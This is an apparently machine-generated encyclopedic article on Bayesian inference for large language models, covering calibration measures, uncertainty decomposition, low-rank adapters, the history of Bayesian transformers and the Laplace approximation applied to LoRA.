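# Bayesian Inference for Large Language Models: Fine-Tuning, Optimisation and Reward Models

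## Calibration, uncertainty and Bayesian inference over weights

Bayesian inference for large language models is a group of methods that keep a probability distribution over a model's weights, whereas ordinary training keeps a single value for each weight. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts and that determine the model's outputs. A distribution over them makes it possible to measure how far the training data settled a question. Bayes' theorem, which underlies these methods, dates from the 1760s, and David MacKay and Radford Neal developed its use for neural networks in the 1990s. Since 2023, researchers have applied it to the small add-on matrices used in much fine-tuning, to language models that guide expensive searches, and to reward models, which score a chatbot's responses by what people prefer.

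### An overconfident model

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller dataset, usually for one task. Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, on the small version of Winogrande, which has 640 training questions. Each question is a sentence with a blank and two options for filling it. In one question, Ian eats Dennis's tripe soup because either Ian or Dennis despises eating intestine, and the model has to choose which man.

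Accuracy on the test questions rose from 51.1%, which is chance level, to 76.0%, but the model's probabilities got worse. Almost a quarter of its answers were still wrong, and it assigned near-certainty to them. *Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) reported the same pattern three years earlier with LLaMA-2-7B, an older and weaker model that reached 67.4% on the same dataset and was just as overconfident.

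Chatbots show a looser version of the problem. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, showed two of them the chemists' shorthand for sulfuric acid, then asked whether the molecule was called "osmium tetroxide" and how confident they were. Both said yes, Bing Chat with 100% confidence and LLaMA-2-70B with 90%. The chatbots generated these percentages as text, whereas the work on fine-tuning concerns the probability that the network computes for each possible answer.

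### Logits, calibration and its measures

A language model outputs a number called a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit, then divides each result by their sum so that the probabilities add up to 1. In a multiple-choice test, researchers usually keep only the logits of the answer letters. If the only options are A, with a logit of 4.6, and B, with a logit of 0, softmax gives A a probability of 0.99. The highest probability is the model's confidence in its answer.

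A model is calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. For example, of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this formally. For every p between 0 and 1, predictions with confidence p should be correct with probability p.

No finite test set can check this for every value of p, so the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins of similar confidence, often 15 of them. In each bin it takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

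ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6, and that 45 of the first group and 24 of the second are right. Accuracy in the 0.9 bin is 45/60 = 0.75, which is 0.15 below the model's confidence. Accuracy in the 0.6 bin is 24/40 = 0.6, so there is no gap. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

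The fine-tuned Qwen model had an accuracy of 76.0% and an ECE of 22.7 points. If it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence was the sum of the two, 98.7%. The same calculation for Yang and colleagues' LLaMA model, which had an ECE of 31.2 points, gives 98.6%. On this assumption, the models were about equally confident even though their accuracy differed by almost nine points.

ECE has weaknesses that matter when reading the literature. A model that gives 0.5 to each option of every two-choice question, whatever the question, scores an ECE of about zero, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, it makes no sense to train a model to minimise ECE alone. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Finally, calibration is a property of averages. If a test set is half history and half chemistry, and a model gets all of the history and half of the chemistry right, then a confidence of 0.75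 on every question is perfectly calibrated over the whole set, even though it is too low for history and too high for chemistry.

For these reasons most papers also report negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is the average over all questions of minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. A correct answer given a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, one given 0.1 adds 2.30, and one given 0.001 adds 6.91, with no upper limit. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that, in expectation, only the true probabilities minimise NLL, so the always-0.5 trick fails here, scoring 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) on every question.

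If the 100 questions in the worked example have two options each, the NLL is 0.66, barely better than random guessing. If the model gave its 60 confident answers at 0.999 instead of 0.9, with the same 45 right, ECE would rise from 9 to 15 points. NLL would double to 1.31, almost entirely because of the 15 confident answers that were wrong.

The fine-tuned Qwen model answered about three out of four questions correctly, but its NLL was 2.614. This is worse than the 1.656 it had before fine-tuning, and almost four times what it would get by giving both options equal probability. The chosen option in a two-way choice has a probability of at least one half, so the correct answers can contribute at most about 0.5 to the NLL. The other 24% of questions account for the rest, averaging between 8.7 and 10.9 each. On those questions, the model therefore gave the right option a typical probability (a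 geometric mean) between 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 54,000.

Training itself pushes models in this direction because it minimises the NLL on the training set. Guo and colleagues explain that once a network classifies nearly all the training examples correctly, it can lower the NLL further only by raising its confidence. They observed this in a 110-layer image classifier. Late in training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse, so the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its choices. They did not claim to have proved the cause. The Winogrande run could easily have overfitted in the same way, because its 5,000 steps of four questions each amount to about 31 passes over the same 640 questions.

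### Bayes' rule for weights

Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights, a point estimate. Many other settings would have fitted 640 questions equally well, and some of them would answer a new question differently. Bayesian inference keeps them all, each with a probability. Write θ for the weights and D for the training data:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) × p(θ) / p(D)

The prior, p(θ), is the distribution over weights before observing the data. A common choice is a Gaussian centred on zero, which makes very large weights improbable. The likelihood, p(D | θ), is the probability that a model with weights θ assigns to all the correct training answers together. Its logarithm is minus the usual training loss, the NLL summed over the training set. The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights after observing the data. Most of its probability is on weights that fit the data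 well and that the prior does not rule out.

Computing the exact posterior requires p(D), the average of the likelihood over all weights the prior allows. Nobody can compute this average for a neural network of any useful size, so practical methods replace the posterior with something simpler, such as a Gaussian around the trained weights (the Laplace approximation) or a simple distribution that an optimiser fits to the posterior (variational inference).

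To answer a question x, a Bayesian model weighs the predictions of all settings by their posterior probability. The result is the Bayesian model average:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

In practice one draws N settings θ₁, …, θ_N from the approximate posterior, runs the model once with each, and takes the mean of the probabilities:

p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/N) × [p(y | x, θ₁) + … + p(y | x, θ_N)]

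Samplawski and colleagues use N = 10. If three samples give an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.40, the average is 0.78. If all three gave 0.99, the average would be 0.99. So averaging lowers confidence only where the sampled models disagree. The hope is that they disagree mostly on questions unlike the training data, because the likelihood has already made them agree on the training data. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) observe that with unlimited data the posterior shrinks to a point and the disagreement disappears.

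### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Disagreement among samples measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and could be reduced with more. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the outcome itself. For example, the next toss of a fair coin is no easier to predict after seeing many past tosses. A Winogrande sentence that careful human readers would interpret differently also has some aleatoric uncertainty.

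A single predicted probability does not separate them. If a model gives 0.5 to each of two answers, the question may be a true toss-up or the model may have met nothing like it in training. The standard way to tell the cases apart uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on it is −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, in units called nats. With two options it runs from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 0.693, when they are level. The decomposition is then:

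entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the individual predictions + disagreement

The left-hand side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual predictions is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew the right weights. The disagreement is the epistemic part, known technically as the mutual information between the answer and the weights. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes it as the reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the weights. For a finite set of sampled models, plain averages are enough to compute these quantities, as *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026) sets out.

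The averaged prediction alone does not show whether sampled models disagree or are each uncertain. If two models give option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the averaged prediction is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. Each model alone has an entropy of 0.325 nats. The difference, 0.37 nats, measures their disagreement, since the models are fairly sure of opposite answers. If both models instead give 0.5, the average and its entropy are unchanged, but each model alone also has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so the disagreement is zero.

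A point estimate has no epistemic uncertainty, however cautious its probabilities, because it amounts to a posterior with all its mass on one setting of the weights. Every sample from that posterior is the same model, so the average prediction equals each individual one. The mutual information, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, is therefore always zero.

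This split helps in deciding what to label, because a few more labelled examples may remove epistemic uncertainty but would not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. Samplawski and colleagues use this same difference of entropies, under the name BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), to choose which questions to label next.

Researchers disagree about how much weight to give the two numbers. Gillis and Trappenberg call the decomposition a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as aleatoric for one class of models and epistemic for another that has access to better features. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) reviews sharper criticisms, including that mutual information does not reach its maximum under complete ignorance. For example, suppose the sampled models' predictions are spread evenly over every probability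 from 0 to 1, which is a fair picture of knowing nothing. The averaged prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and the individual entropies average 0.5 nats. The mutual information is the difference, 0.19 nats, about half of what the two opinionated models produced. The same paper cites evidence that existing estimators fall to near-random performance when the questions have real aleatoric uncertainty, and it recommends a decomposition based on variance.

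*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is sound under a stricter form of calibration, in which the spread of the model's predictions matches the spread of the true probabilities across a group of similar inputs. The aleatoric estimate then equals the true aleatoric uncertainty, averaged over the group. When this demanding condition doesn't hold, the disagreement score is best used to rank questions by how much the sampled models disagree on them, and its value in nats is not very reliable.

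### Low-rank adapters

A posterior over all 8 billion weights of a model like Qwen3-8B is out of practical reach, and most of the work on fine-tuning avoids the attempt by way of LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the technique to make fine-tuning cheaper, with no Bayesian purpose. Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA freezes each pretrained matrix W₀, its base weights, and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so that an input a produces the output

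h = W₀a + BAa

Training changes only A and B. If W₀ has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The adapter has r × (m + n) entries, where the rank r is small, typically 8 in this literature. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, and its rank-8 adapter has 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, which is 256 times fewer. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the original paper reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters than full fine-tuning, at similar or better quality on the models tested.

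Yang and colleagues added rank-8 adapters to some of the matrices in LLaMA-2-7B, which left about 6 million weights to train, less than a tenth of a percent of the model. Bayesian low-rank adaptation places the prior and posterior only on these adapter weights. The Bayesian model average has the same form as before, with the adapter weights in place of θ and the base weights held constant. A Gaussian prior centred on zero reflects the assumption that the task needs only a modest correction to the pretrained model, since the model is unchanged when either of the adapter's matrices, A or B, is zero and their product is therefore zero.

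Even with six million adapter weights, a full table of how each weight varies with every other would have 36 trillion entries, so the methods need further approximations. Winogrande-small has only one training question for every 9,000 or so adapter weights, so a great many different adapters will fit the data. A posterior can represent this uncertainty about the weights, which would not remain after training on trillions of words.

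### The standard comparisons

Papers on Bayesian adapters measure their methods against a handful of older and simpler ones, which stand at varying distances from Bayesian inference.

The method closest to ordinary training is weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step. The logarithm of a Gaussian prior is, up to a constant, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, so training with this penalty finds the peak of the posterior, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Training without the penalty gives the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE). MAP is still a point estimate with no epistemic uncertainty, because it finds the peak of the posterior but not its width. Yang and colleagues label one baseline MAP, but they set its weight decay to 0, so it is effectively an MLE. Guo and colleagues found that strong weight decay improved the calibration of image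 classifiers, even past the point where it began to reduce accuracy. Samplawski and colleagues used a mild setting of 0.01 on Qwen3-8B, which lowered ECE on Winogrande-small only from 22.7 to 22.2 points.

Temperature scaling adjusts a trained model's probabilities without changing its weights. It divides all logits by a single number T before the softmax, with T chosen to minimise NLL on held-out data. A T above 1 makes every prediction less confident. Scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues used it to cut the ECE of a 110-layer image classifier from 16.5 to 1.3 points in a fraction of a second. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) studies models both with and without temperature scaling because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends.

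In the example of the 100 two-option questions, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 0.9 to 0.75, which matches the accuracy of those 60 answers. It also lowers 0.6 to 0.55, which makes the model underconfident on the other 40, where it was already calibrated. ECE drops from 9 points to 2. A single temperature corrects the general level of confidence but cannot treat an unfamiliar question differently from a familiar one with the same logits. Temperature scaling is not Bayesian inference over weights, because it still uses one model and so has no other models' predictions to compare. The method also assumes that the held-out data resemble the questions the model will meet in use. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that under distribution shift, when this assumption fails, a model that was calibrated on the held-out data can be confidently wrong.

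Monte Carlo dropout does produce disagreement. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step and is normally disabled for prediction. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on, running the same input several times and averaging the results. They showed that this is a form of variational inference in which the approximate posterior consists of the trained weights with random parts missing. The method requires no extra training, but all the variants lie close to one trained network, and it tends to understate epistemic uncertainty, especially far from the training data. With a dropout rate of 0.1 and ten passes, the Qwen model's ECE on Winogrande-small was 22.5 points, almost the same as the 22.7 from a single pass through the ordinary adapter.

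A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced deep ensembles in 2017 as an alternative to Bayesian methods, and they later beat most of those methods on calibration, accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. The usual explanation is that separate training runs end in distinct regions of good weights, whereas dropout and most Gaussian approximations explore only one. Properly calibrating the individual networks reduces their advantage.

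Whether an ensemble counts as Bayesian depends partly on the definition. Its average has the same form as the N-sample formula for the Bayesian model average. But each member is the end point of an optimisation, at or near a peak of the posterior, and no rule makes the members land in different regions in proportion to the posterior's mass there. Samplawski and colleagues are therefore generous when they write that an ensemble in principle samples from the true posterior. Papamarkou and colleagues more carefully describe ensembles as methods that use MAP estimates as their samples. Tim Pearce and colleagues showed in 2020 that pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior, instead of towards zero, can bring the ensemble somewhat closer to sampling from the posterior.

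An ensemble of five networks, a common number, needs five times the training and storage of a single network. Adapters make this manageable because the members can share one frozen base model, but each prediction still takes a full pass per member. On Winogrande-small, an ensemble of ten adapters reduced the Qwen model's ECE to 19.8 points and left accuracy unchanged at 76.0%.

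## Why Bayesian deep learning was slow to reach language models

Most of these methods were old by the time anyone tried them on a large language model. MacKay had applied the Laplace approximation to neural networks by 1992. Yet in 2024 Papamarkou and 24 colleagues, who argued that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning, still described Bayesian approaches to language models as "relatively unexplored". They cited recent work on low-rank adapters, Bayesian optimisation and reward models.

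They mainly blamed the amount of computation that Bayesian methods require. Other researchers, including some of the 25, have argued that pretraining leaves Bayesian inference little to improve, or that nobody knows what prior to put on a network's weights. Another complaint is that the field developed around image classification and never found an application that clearly needed it.

### The cost of a posterior

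A Gaussian posterior has a mean for every weight and a covariance for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, the covariance matrix has (7 × 10⁹)² = 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take 98 million terabytes, while the weights fit in 14 gigabytes. Even the 36 trillion entries for Yang and colleagues' adapter weights would take 72 terabytes.

In practice nobody stores the full matrix. The smallest substitute keeps only the diagonal, which holds one variance per weight. This only doubles the memory, but it wrongly treats the weights as independent.

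Another option is to draw samples from the posterior without assuming that it is Gaussian. The simplest method of this kind for large datasets, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics, is ordinary gradient descent with noise added at each step:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − α∇U(θₖ) + √(2α) ξₖ₊₁

Here U is the training loss plus a penalty from the prior, with its gradient estimated on a small batch of data, α is the step size, and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. The noise keeps the weights from settling near a minimum of the loss, and if the steps are small enough, the weights spend time in each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Papamarkou and colleagues note that this converges more slowly than plain gradient descent, because the sampler must still explore the rest of the posterior after finding its peak. Each saved sample also requires storing another full copy of the weights.

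The models in a deep ensemble can be trained in parallel, but Papamarkou and colleagues point out that even leading companies struggle to find enough GPUs to train one large model. They also concede that unless uncertainty estimates take about as much computing power as a point estimate, it may be wiser to use that power to train a more accurate model. This argument was hard to counter while bigger training runs kept producing better language models.

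Some Bayesian approximations add little computation to ordinary training, but this advantage can disappear for language models. The Laplace approximation leaves training unchanged, and Papamarkou and colleagues put the extra work afterwards at a few epochs, or passes over the training data. That is a small addition for an image classifier trained for a hundred epochs. But a language model sees most of its pretraining data only once, so a few epochs would take more computation than pretraining did, unless one estimated the curvature from a small part of the data.

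Two other replies came up in November 2024, when 13 of the 25 authors joined other researchers for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, summarises the talks and debates. Eric Nalisnick reported that giving only part of a network a posterior was enough for competitive uncertainty estimates, and that making the whole network random brought no measurable benefit. Yingzhen Li described Bayesian networks that in theory need less time and memory than ordinary ones, though work to achieve these savings on GPUs was unfinished.

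### Bayesian language models before 2023

Computational demands cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2018 researchers at Google trained a Bayesian version of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, with billions of parameters. *Bayesian Layers* (Tran, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2018) started from a translation model with 2.8 billion weights and gave each weight in its attention and feed-forward layers a mean and a standard deviation, which brought the total to over 5 billion parameters. The researchers trained the model on up to 512 cores of Google's TPU chips.

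The model matched the best existing perplexity (the exponential of the NLL per token, so lower is better), and its predictions varied more. Tran and colleagues suggested that this variation might reflect real uncertainty, since the dataset was small for such a large model, but they gave no calibration results to support this explanation. A second Bayesian transformer, trained on a standard language-modelling benchmark, matched the best ordinary model, with a perplexity of 23.1. Tran and colleagues left the difficulties of applying the method to text for later work.

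In *Bayesian Transformer Language Models for Speech Recognition*, Xue, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested which parts of a Transformer benefit from a posterior over their weights. Their model had six blocks and was trained on 34 million words of transcribed conversation. A posterior over the feed-forward weights of the lowest block alone reduced perplexity from 41.50, the ordinary model's score, to 40.65. Perplexity rose to 42.45 when they extended the posterior to three blocks, and to 74.50 with all six. Xue and colleagues suggest that the lowest block has to absorb most of the variability in the data. The worse results with more blocks may also be partly due to the training procedure, which used a single random draw of the weights at each step.

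At test time they used only the mean of the posterior, so the finished model was a point estimate and the distribution served only to regularise training. This still helped when data were scarce. When they adapted the model to a 167,000-word corpus of elderly people's speech, the speech recogniser's word error rate was 0.37 percentage points lower than the 30.25% achieved with ordinary fine-tuning.

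*Bayesian Attention Modules* (2020), by Xinjie Fan and colleagues, put the distribution on attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. The model computes these weights afresh for each input, so this was not a posterior over trained weights. Fan and colleagues used the method to fine-tune ALBERT, a small pretrained language model, and obtained small gains, for example from 80.86 to 81.40 on one version of the question-answering dataset SQuAD. They left pretraining for future work. *Bayesian Attention Belief Networks* (2021) improved on these results, but its accuracy tests replaced the random attention weights with their expected values, so again a single model made the predictions.

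These experiments showed that a Bayesian language model was feasible and sometimes slightly more accurate, but they gave companies training large models little reason to pay for a Bayesian one.

### Little to gain in pretraining

Laurence Aitchison, who co-wrote both the position paper and Yang and colleagues' paper on Bayesian adapters, has argued that there was never much for Bayesian methods to fix in pretraining. *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes* (Aitchison, 2024) starts from the problem that repeated training on a fixed dataset pushes a model's confidence towards 1. The goal is instead to minimise the expected loss on new data from the same source. That loss depends on the unknown process that generates the data, and the Bayesian model average is the prediction that minimises its expected value under the posterior.

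If each example appears only once in training, the model always predicts text that has played no part in setting its current weights. The loss on each batch is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on new data, which plain gradient descent already minimises. Aitchison concludes that there is no good reason to expect Bayesian inference to improve calibration in this setting. The argument fails on a second pass through the data, because the weights then depend on the examples.

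Single-pass training therefore has no built-in tendency towards overconfidence, but a point estimate may still make different predictions from a Bayesian average. Learning a fact that appears once in trillions of words is still a small-data problem, and even a calibrated point estimate cannot separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Early measurements supported Aitchison's view of calibration. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that large language models were fairly well calibrated on suitably formatted multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the base model, which had only been pretrained, was well calibrated, and that calibration got worse after the post-training that turned it into an assistant.

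Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the result to open-ended answers in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Next-token probabilities are not much use here, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer in different words. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia, base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with under a billion weights.

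Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a miscalibrated model could easily lower its loss. Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when its confidence is 70%. It could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from its top answer in those cases. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its loss. They conjecture that pretraining finds these adjustments whenever they are easy to learn, which requires the model to be able to estimate its likely answers before it starts writing.

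Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition, because the model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned this way on mathematics were underconfident. On school-level problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples.

### Calibration after post-training

The evidence looks very different for post-trained models, which are the ones people mostly use. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They ran each tuned model twice, once with the questions as plain text and once in the chat format it was trained on. Their ECE uses the probabilities of all four options, whereas the usual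 version uses only that of the chosen option, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for Winogrande.

| Model | Base, ECE (points) | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

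Tuning made every model more accurate but worse calibrated. The average expected calibration error (ECE) rose from about 6 to 22 points in the chat format, mostly because of the tuning itself. The models were also more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own rather than the user's. This difference averaged 27 points when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for confidence in words such as "high" or "very low".

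The type of post-training seems to affect calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-weight model. The base version and the one trained only on example responses were better calibrated than the third, which had also gone through direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They point out that only the first two kinds of training minimise NLL, which is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. But *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that several open models became overconfident on MMLU after training on example responses. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct token to the others, reduced this overconfidence with almost no loss of accuracy.

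The leading commercial models usually have no public base versions to compare, and researchers mostly have to ask the models how confident they are. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers in the top confidence band, where its stated confidence averaged about 98% but its accuracy was about 82%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the same questions, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

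Neither scale nor a later release date guarantees good calibration. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports ECEs of 12 or 13 points for the three best-calibrated models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 had the second-highest accuracy in that study but an ECE of 27 points. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones of the same generation, but one of Google's newest small models had the worst calibration of all.

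These results give limited support to Bayesian methods, because a posterior helps only where a lack of data leaves the weights uncertain. Much of the damage from post-training appears to come from its objective. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, for example, that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for them reward confident guessing. If every plausible setting of the weights produces confident guesses, samples from the posterior will agree and averaging their predictions will change little.

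### Priors over weights

Few people have prior beliefs about an individual weight in a neural network. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) argues that informative priors on single weights are ruled out because their effects cannot be interpreted. The usual zero-centred Gaussian prior is chosen largely for convenience.

In *Pathologies in priors and inference for Bayesian transformers*, Cinquin, Horn and colleagues (2021) tested Bayesian inference in small transformers. On handwritten digits, ordinary maximum-likelihood training reached 97.9% accuracy with an ECE of 2.2 points. The Laplace approximation was slightly worse on both, at 97.2% and 3.5 points. Variational inference with a Gaussian posterior reached 10.1% accuracy, about the same as random guessing. On labelling words by part of speech, both Bayesian methods had lower accuracy and higher ECE than ordinary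 training.

To test whether the prior was the problem, they examined the weights of ordinary trained transformers and chose priors that resembled them. This improved the likelihood from variational inference by up to a third on the digits but by less than 5% on the other tasks, and it never made the method competitive. The standard priors also sometimes made models overconfident before training. A model that has seen no data should give each of the ten digits nearly equal probability, with an entropy near ln 10 = 2.30. With weights drawn from the standard priors, the entropy was sometimes as low as 1.

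The experiments are good evidence that the prior was part of the problem. They are weaker evidence about exact Bayesian inference, because a score of 10% suggests that the variational optimisation had failed. Cinquin and colleagues got competitive results when they placed the distribution over the attention weights instead of the trained weights, much as Fan and colleagues had done.

One answer is to put the prior on the functions a network can compute, since people have beliefs about those, such as that similar inputs should get similar outputs. Some participants at Dagstuhl thought this was easier than choosing priors for weights. Papamarkou and colleagues agree that the prior over functions is what matters for generalisation, but they warn that working with it can take a lot of computation and that some of the training objectives are ill-defined.

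Another approach is to centre the prior on weights that already work, as Xue and colleagues did with those of an ordinary trained transformer. Cinquin and colleagues objected that this is not strictly Bayesian, since a prior should not come from the data used to update it. Fine-tuning largely avoids the objection, because the pretrained weights come from other data. A zero-centred prior on an adapter is in effect centred on the pretrained model, though how narrow to make it is still a matter of judgement.

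### Benchmarks and applications

Bayesian deep learning developed its methods largely on image classifiers, which choose one label from a fixed list and train for many epochs on the same pictures. Averaging the sampled models' probabilities is simple for a single label, but it is much less clear what to average for a paragraph of text. Participants at Dagstuhl criticised their field's over-reliance on image benchmarks, and Papamarkou and colleagues add that the field has no agreed way to measure the quality of epistemic uncertainty.

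Software was another obstacle. Tran and colleagues wrote in 2018 that software rather than hardware was holding back this kind of research, and they built their library to fix that. Six years later, Papamarkou and colleagues still found Bayesian methods harder to apply than standard deep learning, and called for tools that could split very large models across many processors.

Better tests and tools would not have created demand, though. Papamarkou and colleagues ask which uses of language models would benefit from Bayesian inference, and admit that the field needs applications that go "beyond proof-of-concept". The Dagstuhl participants counted uncertainty estimates among the main benefits of Bayesian methods but accepted that other techniques can sometimes supply them. These include rescaling a trained model's confidence, and conformal prediction, which uses held-out examples to produce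 sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen rate. Fortuin and colleagues write that researchers had expected too much of Bayesian methods, been disappointed, and perhaps lost faith in them.

The participants saw a better case for Bayesian methods in sequential learning, where a model has to update as data arrive without retraining from scratch. They also proposed benchmarks for active learning, which chooses what to label next, and for fine-tuning language models on small datasets. In a seminar debate on the motion "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs", opponents replied that Bayesian methods have many uses in clinical trials and scientific experiments, where data are scarce. This is a fair defence of Bayesian statistics, but it gives little reason to apply Bayesian methods to language models.

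### What changes with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a small dataset weakens the objection that Bayesian methods need too much compute and memory. For an adapter with 6 million weights, a diagonal posterior adds 6 million variances to a model with 7 billion weights. Ten sampled adapters take up about 120 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the base weights they share. A full covariance matrix is still impractical and predictions still take more compute, but training and storage are no longer prohibitive.

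Aitchison's argument assumes a single pass through fresh text, and he explicitly exempts training like the Winogrande run, which made about 31 passes over the same questions. In his Dagstuhl talk he recommended low-rank adapters as an easier place to apply Bayesian methods, but he expects the opportunity to shrink as developers use larger datasets in post-training. If he is right, Bayesian adapters will matter most to people with a specialised task and a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and much less to the companies that build the base models.

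Bayesian fine-tuning of language models is no longer "relatively unexplored". Laplace-LoRA, Yang and colleagues' 2023 method, now has alternatives that learn the posterior during training, including some built on the variational optimiser IVON, and in 2026 Samplawski and colleagues published a common test bed for Bayesian adapters. The models are hardly larger, however, with 7 billion weights in Yang and colleagues' experiments and 8 billion in Samplawski and colleagues'. Both still use a point estimate for the base weights, and a short fine-tuning run on a few hundred questions is very different from the large-scale post-training that makes chatbots overconfident.

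## The Laplace approximation on low-rank adapters

Laplace-LoRA makes an adapter Bayesian after training. It keeps the trained weights and estimates how far they could move before the model fitted its training data noticeably worse. Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as the first Bayesian method designed for language model adapters. Samplawski and colleagues note that nearly all later papers on the subject copied its tests. Other researchers have since applied it to models that predict molecular properties and to reward models.

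### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The method starts with ordinary fine-tuning, which produces the trained adapter weights θ̂. The prior on each adapter weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ, where λ is the prior precision. A large λ means that the weights are expected to be small.

Close to its peak, the logarithm of the posterior is roughly a parabola. Expanding it to second order around θ̂ gives

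log p(θ | D) ≈ log p(θ̂ | D) − ½ (θ − θ̂)ᵀ (H + λI) (θ − θ̂)

H is the Hessian of the training loss, the matrix of its second derivatives, which measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The prior adds λI, a curvature of λ in every direction. There is no first-order term because the slope at a peak is zero. A distribution whose logarithm is a downward parabola is Gaussian, so the approximate posterior is Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance (H + λI)⁻¹. The variance is small in directions where the loss curves sharply and large where it is flat.

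In practice, θ̂ is not quite at the posterior's peak. Yang and colleagues trained without weight decay and stopped after a fixed number of steps, so the prior had no influence on the final weights. The method ignores this discrepancy, which may be a problem when choosing λ.

If training stops short of a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, which would imply a negative variance. Yang and colleagues therefore replace it with the Fisher information matrix:

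F = Σₙ E[∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ̂) ∇ log p(y | xₙ, θ̂)ᵀ], with y drawn from p(y | xₙ, θ̂)

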